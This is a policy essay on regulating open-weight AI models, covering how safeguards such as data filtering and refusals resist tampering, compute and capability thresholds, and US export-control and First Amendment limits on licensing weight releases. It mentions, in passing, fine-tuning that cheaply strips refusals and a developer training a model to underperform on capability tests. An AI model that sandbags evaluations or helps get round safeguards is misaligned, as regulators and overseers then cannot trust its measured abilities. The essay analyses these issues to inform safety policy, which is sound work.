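A law could require safeguards that are "reasonably resistant" to tampering, but an agency would have no agreed way to tell whether a model met the standard. Researchers count resistance in steps, tokens, computing, money or effort, and the results vary enormously even in the same unit:

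| Study | Safeguard | Largest model tested, in weights | Further training that undid it, or that it withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering of biology text | 6.9 billion | Withstood up to 300 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering of viral proteins | 3 billion | Undone within 1.4 billion tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering of medical text | 1 billion | Undone by 0.1 million tokens |
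| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering plus suppression | 1 billion | Undone by 2.1 million tokens |
| Roland and colleagues | Removable modules | 5 billion | Largely withstood 0.5 million tokens, the only amount tested |

Filtering a model's training text withstood further training on 300 million tokens in one study but failed after 100,000 in another. The studies differed in subject, filter, model size and definition of success. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text. A developer free to choose its own measure could make almost any safeguard look strong or weak.

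An agency also couldn't rely on proof that the developer had filtered its data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that even a perfect filter doesn't determine how quickly a model can learn the missing material later. In an experiment, a simple adjustment to the weights changed how quickly the model learned without changing its outputs. A model might therefore resist one standard attack but fail quickly against a slightly different one, so testers need to be free to vary their methods.

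Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems, several of which concern information that a regulator would need. One is which attacks a test must include, since trying every combination would be impractical. Another is how much the difficulty of getting dangerous data hinders attackers. A third is whether a model can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless text that a filter lets through.

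Checking a developer's account of its training would be difficult too. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it had left out certain data, without revealing the data it did use. Casper and colleagues say that producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing. An inspector could look at the developer's records, but couldn't tell from the published weights alone what the filter had removed.

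### What each duty is worth

Testing before release is useful even if every safeguard fails, because the results can persuade a developer or regulator not to publish the weights. The evaluator should give the altered model documents and a search tool, since users will do the same. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks show only the minimum an attacker could achieve, which supports a wider safety margin for open releases.

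A duty to filter training data could reduce the risk in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised and good data may be hard to get. It would do more against a lone beginner than against a state laboratory, which has its own experts and documents. The protection could also end abruptly if one capable group restores the missing knowledge and posts the result. An agency can't easily verify a filter or predict its effect, so requiring the altered model to pass a test would be better than prescribing filtering. Developers would then have a reason to filter, and could switch to modules or suppression if those work better.

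Staged release depends less on durable safeguards, because the developer's filters and monitoring keep working while the model stays on its own servers.

A duty to train refusals does little against anyone looking for a model without them, but it can still help other people. A teenager using a homework app built on an open model may ask about self-harm, and the app's maker may have added no protection of its own. Most businesses also don't want to remove refusals. The duty would cost little for a company that already trains its model to follow instructions. However, the refusals shouldn't be so broad that they block the kind of defensive work Hugging Face needed to do in July.

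Supporters of required safeguards reply that a measure can be worth having even if some people defeat it. Casper and colleagues argue that each method is imperfect but helps, and that combining several can substantially improve safety. *Deep Ignorance* provides some evidence for this, since filtering and circuit breaking together protected models against some attacks better than either method alone. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss durable safeguards, and want more investment in them. A legal duty might encourage that investment, which companies now have little incentive to make. Casper and colleagues reviewed ten popular language model families in 2025 and found no mention of training for tamper resistance for any of them.

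The reply is convincing as long as nobody treats a removable safeguard as a reason to publish a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation. A law could avoid this by requiring basic refusals for the benefit of ordinary users, but counting a safeguard in favor of publication only if it survives the evaluator's attempts to remove it.

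## Where a legal threshold could be drawn

A law that imposed any of these duties would have to define which developers owe them. A threshold can fail by covering a harmless model or by leaving out a dangerous one. It also has to be simple, usable before training and open to outside checks. These are the criteria for California's yearly review in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

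No single threshold does all of this. The most promising option is to require a short test for every model above a low compute threshold, then use the results to decide which models need a full test.

### Why a compute threshold ages

Training compute is popular with legislators because a developer can estimate it in advance with simple arithmetic. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of general ability, then fitted a simple equation:

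ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The estimates averaged 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

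At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two. Using 5 × 10^24 FLOP again, the example company could match today's 10^25 models in less than five months. It could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three state laws, in about 20 months.

These dates are rough. Ho and colleagues give a range from no yearly improvement at all to fiftyfold, mostly because the Llama families disagree about k:

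| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^25 FLOP becomes after a year | Time until a 10^26 ability takes 5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4 times | 2.5 × 10^24 | 26 months |
| Original Llama | 5 times | 2 × 10^24 | 22 months |
| All three families | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 5 × 10^23 | 12 months |

The calculation also assumes that methods improve at the same rate for small and large models. Many improvements help large training runs more, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Small developers may therefore catch up more slowly than the table suggests. The scale measures general ability, so the cost of a particular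 skill, such as writing exploits, could fall faster or slower.

Distillation, by contrast, may let a developer reach a given ability with far less compute than the sixfold estimate implies, because a developer that can train on a stronger model's outputs doesn't have to wait for better methods. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their analysis because much of these models' ability comes from computing that someone else paid for.

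Compute is also becoming harder to count. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the total should include the compute another model used to write the training text, or the work a developer repeats after a run crashes. States could answer differently, and a developer near the threshold could choose the counting method that keeps its total below it.

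### Claude models below 10^26

The states' threshold may already be too high to cover much of the frontier. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates had been much higher. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter there guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

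If even one Claude model exceeded 10^26, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the state laws and has duties as a company. But the duty to publish a report at release applies only to models above that threshold, so it would not cover most of the Claude models from 2026. A competitor that trained only models below the threshold would have no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue.

The consequences for open-weight models are larger. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, a developer that trails by several months can probably train its models with even less. Thinking Machines used roughly a ninth of the states' threshold to train Inkling. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP may therefore not cover some of the most capable open models, including ones from large companies.

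If California's threshold misses a model it should cover, the state currently loses little more than some information. SB 53 sets no particular safety standards, according to a California Assembly analysis, and only requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks. Misses would matter more if the state required more of developers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

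### A lower or falling compute line

A legislature could lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, which would cover the example model but also every harmless general-purpose model of that size. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the law requires of developers. A company that spent $4 million on training can easily fill in a form or run a short test, but a $1 million evaluation would cost it a quarter as much as the training did.

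The threshold could also fall automatically to keep pace with better methods. If a threshold of 10^26 fell sixfold every year, it would reach 10^23, typical of a model with a billion weights, in less than four years. By then it would cover many models that were no more dangerous than before, because their developers hadn't adopted the newest methods. A falling threshold would miss fewer dangerous models, but mainly by raising many more false alarms.

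California has twice considered letting officials adjust the threshold. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. From 2027, a state agency would have updated that definition every year by regulation. An early version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power, but legislators removed it and now receive yearly recommendations instead. Such a power would let officials respond to evidence, which a fixed formula can't do. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would be enough, because government has little technical expertise to spare and compute is becoming a worse guide to ability, however often officials revise the threshold.

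### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that such a threshold would give developers a reason not to test their models. For example, a company that never ran a biology test would not learn that its model had crossed the threshold.

Most of that incentive would disappear if the law required every developer above a low compute threshold to start with the cheap test that Mougan and colleagues propose, because skipping the test would itself break the law. This first test has to be short and can't be a full evaluation. In a thorough test for biological weapons, as described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices could attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, while evaluators measure how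 much the model improves their success. Few small developers could organise that, and it would be wasteful for most models.

A short test needs far less computing. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack would cost $460 with GLM-5.2, and fine-tuning the model first to remove its refusals might add tens of dollars. Setting up the test and interpreting the results probably costs more than the computing, but the example company could afford it. The company could also test the same altered copy on a set of difficult biology questions.

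Suppose developers release 110 models above the compute line in a year, of which ten are dangerous. The short test flags nine of the dangerous models and ten of the harmless ones, so evaluators run 19 full tests instead of 110. At the illustrative price of $1 million per full test, the bill falls from $110 million to $19 million, but the short test misses one dangerous model. A stricter pass mark might catch it, but evaluators would have to run more full tests.

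#### A single score as a screen

Using scores that developers already collect would take even less work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories pace their work by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds it a poor basis for a limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Loss is even less suitable for a law that covers many companies, because each laboratory measures it on its own data and in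 its own units.

Kaplan would rather track an index of what finished models can do, along with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Epoch index uses Ho and colleagues' method. It combines whatever benchmark results exist, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, and the calculation takes seconds.

However, an index of general ability would miss models with a specialised skill, such as GLM-5.3, if it were the only screen. It could also flag a model that is excellent at mathematics but no help to a criminal. A high score could reasonably trigger a closer look, but developers of low-scoring models should still have to run short tests in hacking and biology.

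#### Who can check the result

A developer could try to pass a capability test by testing carelessly or by training the model to do badly. Open release makes this easier to catch, because anyone can rerun the test on the published weights. Nobody can read training compute from the files. For open models, a capability test therefore better meets California's criterion that outsiders should be able to verify who is covered. But outsiders can rerun the test only after publication, when the developer can be fined but the weights can't be recalled. An agency would need to repeat some tests before release, perhaps on a random sample of models.

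Capability thresholds give companies less advance notice. The example company would know before training that it would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but not whether the finished model would pass the capability tests. The tests also constantly need replacing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities they track are getting harder to measure. An agency would need to be able to change the tests without a new statute.

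### Distance from the best model

Another option is to cover any model within a certain distance of the current leader. Such a line would never need updating and would cover a fairly stable number of models. In late 2025, according to Ho and colleagues, the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other on the ability scale, while the frontier was advancing by about 0.55 points a year. A line 0.2 points below the leader would therefore have covered models up to about four months behind. Today's leading open-weight models trail by three to seven months, depending on the field and the test, so they would fall on both sides of the line.

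As with the EU's test for designating models, a model can drop below such a line without becoming any safer. The jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview would have immediately freed the developers of some trailing models from their duties. The threshold is least reliable after a large jump, when officials most need to watch what open developers do next.

A fixed reference model would work better. A law could cover every later model that writes exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, however far the frontier has moved. GLM-5.3 came close enough to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench that it would have needed a full test before Z.AI published the weights. This is a capability threshold defined by a known model instead of an abstract definition of danger. Its weakness is that a closed developer has to reach the dangerous level and recognise it first.

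### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Accountants already track spending, a company usually knows its budget in advance, and start-ups would be exempt. If a large developer tried to avoid the law by splitting itself into smaller firms, courts could treat the parts as one company, as they already do in banking and labour law.

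The argument for supervising whole companies rests on a comparison with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a bank's mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators approve drugs individually, since a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of what the manufacturer does next. An open-weight model is more like the drug in this respect. Supervising the company makes good sense for a closed developer that updates its service every week, but the main decision in an open release is made once, about a single model.

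Ball and Ramakrishnan also designed their proposal to address the risks of the most advanced systems. They concede that it could miss dangerous models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. If only a few companies made such models, a second set of rules for companies might cover them, but they don't expect the number of companies to stay small. They see strict limits on possessing powerful models as a serious threat to personal liberty, and put more hope in making infrastructure harder to attack.

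A fixed spending threshold also becomes outdated as spending grows. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). A company could now exceed the $1 billion threshold while spending a fortieth of what Anthropic does. The threshold would gradually cover more companies behind the frontier, but the example company's $4 million training run is still only 1/250 of that amount.

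Revenue is no better a guide to which models are dangerous. A previous version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold for its heavier duties at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis. A later version raised it to $500 million. The example company, with $40 million in revenue, is below both thresholds.

### People who modify models

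A law also has to specify when someone who changes an existing model takes on duties. SB 1047 set the threshold at $10 million spent on fine-tuning a covered model. At the chip speed and price used earlier, $10 million buys about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice what the example company used for its entire model. The EU's one-third rule sets a lower threshold for a model of this size, but neither rule covers someone who removes the model's refusals at low cost.

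This gap may be smaller than it looks. If the original developer had to test a copy of the model with its refusals removed, the results already cover the danger that a modifier exposes by removing them. Requiring thousands of hobbyists to repeat the test would add little.

A law could treat modifiers differently if they add a dangerous skill. If another company had turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, Z.AI's tests of the earlier model might not have predicted what the new one could do. The law could require the short test from anyone who publishes a model they trained specifically to find software flaws, or trained on virology data. If the modified model scored much higher than the original, it would need a full test. The same rule could cover companies that distil a stronger model, since it depends on the new model's abilities, whatever their source.

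This rule would rely on modifiers to describe their work honestly, and an anonymous uploader has little reason to. Leaving all the duties with the original developers would be easier to enforce, because there are far fewer of them than modifiers. But it would make developers answerable for modifications they never saw, which could discourage open release.

### The example company under each threshold

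The table shows how each threshold would treat the example company's model, given 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute and $40 million in revenue. These figures don't show whether the model is dangerous, so the table covers both cases.

| Threshold | Does it cover the model? | If the model is harmless | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP | No | Correctly spared | Miss |
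| Compute above 10^24 FLOP | Yes | False alarm | Caught |
| Compute line that falls sixfold a year from 10^26 | After about 20 months | False alarm from then on | Miss until then |
| Full capability test for every model | Yes | False alarm: pays for a full test | Caught, unless the test fails |
| Within about four months of the best model | Only if it is that close | False alarm if it is close | Miss if the leaders are further ahead |
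| Revenue above $500 million | No | Correctly spared | Miss |
| Spending above $1 billion a year | No | Correctly spared | Miss |
| $10 million spent on modifying a covered model | No: the company trained it from scratch | Correctly spared | Miss |
| Compute above 10^24, then a short test | Yes, for the short test | Minor false alarm: pays for a short test | Caught, unless the short test fails |

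Mistakes cost the least under the combined threshold, because a company can tell in advance from the compute line that it will have to run the short test, and only a worrying result leads to a large expense. But the line at 10^24 FLOP will become outdated, as any compute line would. If the sixfold estimate is right, an ability that takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP now will take less than 10^24 in about 11 months, so an agency would have to review the number at least once a year. It would also need a separate rule for distilled and modified models, which can be dangerous at almost any level of compute.

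The number of developers the combined threshold would cover is uncertain. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems. At the EU's much lower threshold of 10^23, the AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies, and the AI Accountability Lab identified about 60 models that needed a training-data summary. Both EU figures are probably undercounts, since small developers are easy to overlook. A threshold of 10^24 would likely cover dozens of companies rather than thousands, but a legislature should ask for a proper count before choosing the threshold.

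It should also ask evaluators what they charge. The computing for a short test costs hundreds of dollars, but the $1 million used here for a full evaluation is only an illustration. If a full evaluation cost $100,000, the example company could pay for it with about 2.5 percent of its training budget. At $3 million, it would cost nearly as much as training the model, and small developers could meet the duty only if the government paid.

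## Whether US law permits a licence to publish weights

A government that wants to keep a dangerous model private has to stop the developer before it publishes. It could require a licence, meaning official permission to publish, not the contract that comes with the files. In the United States, the executive branch may not have the power to create this requirement without a new statute. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, also limits what even Congress and the states can require.

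### Export control and published technology

Export control is the executive branch's most promising existing power. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology. Companies may need a licence to send a listed item abroad, depending on the item and destination. Sharing listed technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export.

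The bureau can move faster than most agencies because the Act lets it change the rules without first asking for public comments. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the usual process for an important federal rule, which can include up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days for public comment and another 90 days of review. The total can reach eight months, not counting the drafting. Open models currently trail closed ones in hacking by less time than that.

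However, export rules normally don't cover published technology or software. Something counts as published once anyone can get it, for example from a public website, and pass it on freely. Controlling it would usually be pointless, because a foreign government could simply download it. The example company's weights are on a public site under Apache 2.0, so they are outside the rules.

Commerce wrote the exclusion for published material into its own regulations, so it could try to narrow the exclusion. It has already done so for files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a firearm, which stay under export control even if someone posts them online. Commerce could write a similar exception for the weights of models that pass a danger threshold.

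A developer would have a good argument against that exception. Posting weights makes them available to Americans and foreigners at once, so an export licence would in practice be a licence to publish at home. Congress gave Commerce power over exports and didn't mention AI models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that restricting open releases would take a new and explicit statute. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) is slightly more hopeful and thinks the Court's rulings have left the federal government a "narrow path".

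The Defense Production Act is a weaker basis for a licence. President Biden relied on it in his 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked. Mark and Scher point out that the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence. It might let the government collect information about large training runs, but none of its provisions clearly allows officials to forbid publication.

#### What export control did to Anthropic

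The Commerce Department issued an export control order in 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that, from 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States, and couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The administration lifted the controls after weeks of negotiations, according to Feedbagel's *Trump Administration Uses Export Controls to Shut Down Anthropic's AI Research Tool*.

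Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. For an American model, the obvious chokepoint is the developer's servers before release, so the Commerce Department might order the example company not to upload its next model.

The legal basis for the Anthropic order was also uncertain. Someone who uses a closed model receives its answers, not its weights, so it isn't obvious that anything on the control list has been exported. An order against uploading weights would avoid this problem, because uploading would send the files themselves out of the country. But it would raise the harder question of whether Commerce can control publication at all.

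### The January 2025 rule

The Biden administration considered open weights when it wrote the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from 18 allied countries and territories. Officials would review applications for most other destinations with a presumption of denial. Foreign customers could still use the models through an app or programming interface.

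The rule exempted all published weights. The bureau knew of no open model above 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now", and mentioned small research groups that study AI safety and small companies that had built leading translation tools on open models. Fine-tuning an open model didn't end the exemption unless it took a great deal of compute. A company could add at least 2 × 10^25 operations, four times what the example company used for its whole model, and still export the result without a licence.

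Closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt too. If the best open model was as capable as a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, developers could freely export any closed model below that level. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert a closed model when they could download a better one. Each stronger open release would therefore have loosened the controls on closed models.

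Here the bureau wrote the marginal-risk argument into a regulation and applied it to all the models this dispute is about. It expected foreign developers to keep releasing capable models, which would make controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier "ineffective". That reasoning is stronger now that many of the best open models are Chinese. The bureau's other reason, that open models were much weaker, is less convincing now that the best one trails by only a few months.

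Companies never had to follow most of the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was due to begin, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the press release counted as a rule. In February 2026, Commerce sent the White House a final rule to repeal parts of the framework, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether Commerce has since formally repealed the framework.

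### What courts have decided about computer code

Congress could give officials the authority to block a release by passing a statute such as the draft SAFE AI Act, but a statute couldn't settle whether blocking a release violates the right to free speech. No court has decided whether weights are speech, so lawyers argue from three older cases about computer code.

**Bernstein.** In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated encryption as a weapon and refused to let him share the code or his academic paper about it, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. A district court ruled that source code, which people write and can read, is speech, and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two to one. The full court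 then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, so that opinion isn't binding on any court. The government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his website for a course on computers and the law. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court didn't decide whether the export rules on encryption code were valid, and sent the case back to the lower court because the government had changed them.

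Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Film studios sued him under a copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech, but it upheld an order barring Corley from posting the program or linking to it, because the law targeted what the program did to a DVD and not any idea it expressed.

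The cases give source code some protection but let the government regulate its effects. Corley is the most useful precedent for a regulator, but it concerned a court order made after a trial, not a rule that everyone must get an official's permission before publishing.

### Are weights expression or a working tool?

One argument for First Amendment protection is based on what language models produce. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech, and that otherwise the government would decide which answers AI may give. Another essay in Lawfare calls language models themselves a form of "pure speech", because developers make them from human expression to produce more of it. Readers also have rights, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post, even though its foreign authors may have had no First Amendment rights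 themselves.

The opposing argument is that nobody reads weights. A programmer can learn an idea from Snuffle's source code but almost nothing from a list of 83 billion numbers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the human-written code used to train a model but not the weights. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, and read Bernstein as denying object code protection. That reading overstates Bernstein, because the Ninth Circuit panel left the question open. The court in Corley also remarked that a novel written in object code would still be a novel.

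Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies the tool argument to a bill that would restrict sharing a model's weights if the developer couldn't certify that the model was safe. It argues that such a bill would restrict weights because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions on source code. Salib takes the middle position that AI outputs aren't protected speech but AI systems get some weaker protection as tools for speech, as loudspeakers do.

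The tool argument is stronger for hacking than for biological dangers. A model that breaks into a network acts on other machines, as Corley's program acted on DVDs. A model that explains how to make a virus more infectious does harm through the information it gives someone, and the First Amendment protects information most clearly. A court could therefore uphold a restriction based on a hacking test more easily than one based on a biology test, even though the harm from biology could be much worse.

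If a rule targets the subject of speech, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive this test. If the rule is neutral about content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding. The government usually has to show only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest.

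Mark and Scher think a licence could survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that an attack was near. But that law covered help given to particular groups and did not restrict independent speech. A developer that publishes weights for everyone isn't working with a terrorist group, even if one later downloads them.

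The Supreme Court has given few hints on this question. After a 2024 case about social media feeds, Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* read some of the justices' remarks as a sign that the First Amendment might not stop burdensome AI regulation. The case didn't directly concern AI, so those remarks are weak evidence.

### Why a licence before publication is especially suspect

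A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech in advance. American courts distrust such rules more than punishment afterwards, because an official can silence someone before anybody has shown that the speech is harmful, and the public may never learn what was suppressed. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher say the test for such a ban is whether publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

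A dangerous open-weight model would easily meet part of that test, since nobody can recall published weights. The "immediate" requirement is harder to meet, because the first serious misuse might come months later. The courts' preference for punishment after publication also suits open weights badly, since a fine doesn't undo a release.

The closest example of a successful restraint is from 1979, when a district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. A case about weights could easily end the same way if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model while the case is in court.

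Licensing schemes can survive if they limit officials' power. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Mark and Scher list four protections that a scheme for AI models would need:

1. **Clear standards.** The law tells officials which findings justify a refusal, so that they can't reject a model because they dislike its politics.
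2. **A prompt decision.** Officials have to decide within a short, fixed time.
3. **Review by a court.** The developer can quickly get a judge's decision.
4. **The burden of proof on the government.** Officials have to show that the model is dangerous. The developer doesn't have to prove that it is safe.

Courts don't require all of these for a content-neutral permit, such as one for a large event in a park, though officials still need adequate standards. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible advice for legislators, because the protections are a small burden compared with having a court strike down the scheme after dangerous models are already public. They also help guard against arbitrary decisions by officials,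 even if weights turn out not to be speech.

Such a scheme could let the example company publish 30 days after submitting the results of its short test, unless the government objected. If officials objected, they would have to go to court at once and prove that the altered model gives serious help with one of the dangers named in the law. In the meantime, the company could sell monitored access and publish its code and research. Anthropic's draft bill comes close to this design, because the Commerce Department would have to go to a judge to block a release.

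Some supporters of stricter duties want developers to demonstrate safety before they publish, which conflicts with the fourth protection. A law could still require the developer to supply the evidence, as long as the government had to prove its case from it. The administration's current review would offer little of the first protection if it became compulsory. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* that the administration hasn't released its framework publicly, so it isn't clear which models it covers.

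### Testing, reporting and bans, ranked by legal risk

A duty to test models before release carries the least legal risk. It would need a statute, because the executive has no clear power to impose it on every developer. The First Amendment objection is weak if developers may publish the weights regardless of the result, since the duty then regulates how a company prepares a product. The duty is safest if it covers both open and closed models, because a law that applied only to open releases would single out publishing. Requiring a waiting period adds some risk, and allowing developers to publish only models that pass would turn the test into a licence.

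A reporting duty is somewhat riskier because it makes a company say something. LawAI describes three standards that courts use for such laws. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates content, intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, and the most lenient standard covers plain factual disclosures about a product. A list of tests and scores should be easier to defend than a statement of the company's views on catastrophic risk. Confidential reports to an agency would probably be safer still, and the Defense Production Act may already allow the executive to demand some of them.

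*X.AI v. Bonta* is an early test of such duties. Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to block the older California law that probably requires the example company to document its training data. The case had reached the Ninth Circuit by July 2026, when the Open Markets Institute (2026) joined a brief supporting California. A broad win for xAI could also threaten the state frontier laws' requirements for public reports.

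A ban carries by far the most legal risk, though how much depends on its form. An order against publishing one model, issued by a judge who has seen its test results, has a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge. A ban on all open-weight models above some level of compute would probably be struck down if weights count as speech, because it would cover many harmless models.

| Rule, from least to most risky | Could the executive impose it without a new statute? | What no court has decided |
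|---|---|---|
| Testing duty, with publication allowed afterwards | Probably not | Whether a required test for dangerous answers regulates the content of speech |
| Reporting duty | Perhaps in part, under the Defense Production Act | Which standard applies to reports on a model's dangers |
| Court order against one dangerous model | Perhaps, if Commerce narrows its exclusion for published technology | Whether weights are speech, and whether a future attack by unknown people is immediate enough |
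| Licence for every capable model | Very doubtful | Whether a licence for weights needs all four protections |
| Ban on a whole class of open models | Very doubtful | Whether export law reaches publication at home |

A ban is even harder to defend for a model that trails the frontier. The government would have to explain how the ban prevents harm when people can download a similar model from abroad, and the bureau's own reasoning in January 2025 would help the developer's case. The government's case is strongest against the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability, before anyone else has published an equivalent.

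## Whether rules can reach hosts and foreign developers

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The ranking changes from month to month, according to the Atlantic Council, but Chinese laboratories have led since 2025. An American law can't stop Moonshot AI from publishing a model, and copies spread within hours of a release. Opponents of new duties conclude that national rules would restrict only the developers who comply with them. An article in Just Security argues that restrictions are unlikely to succeed when people on every continent release, fine-tune and adapt open models.

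This objection is strong for small models and determined users. It is weaker for the largest models, because few people can run one without renting machines from a company that some government can locate and fine.

### How people get and run a large model

Moonshot uploaded the files for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, to Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. They take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and they fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has them can pass them on directly or post them on another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China.

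Running the model is harder. The weights alone would fill 12 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, so in practice a user needs two standard eight-chip servers. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Few people own such machines, but many can rent them. At the $3 an hour per chip used earlier, two servers cost $48 an hour. Other users skip the download and pay a company that already hosts the model.

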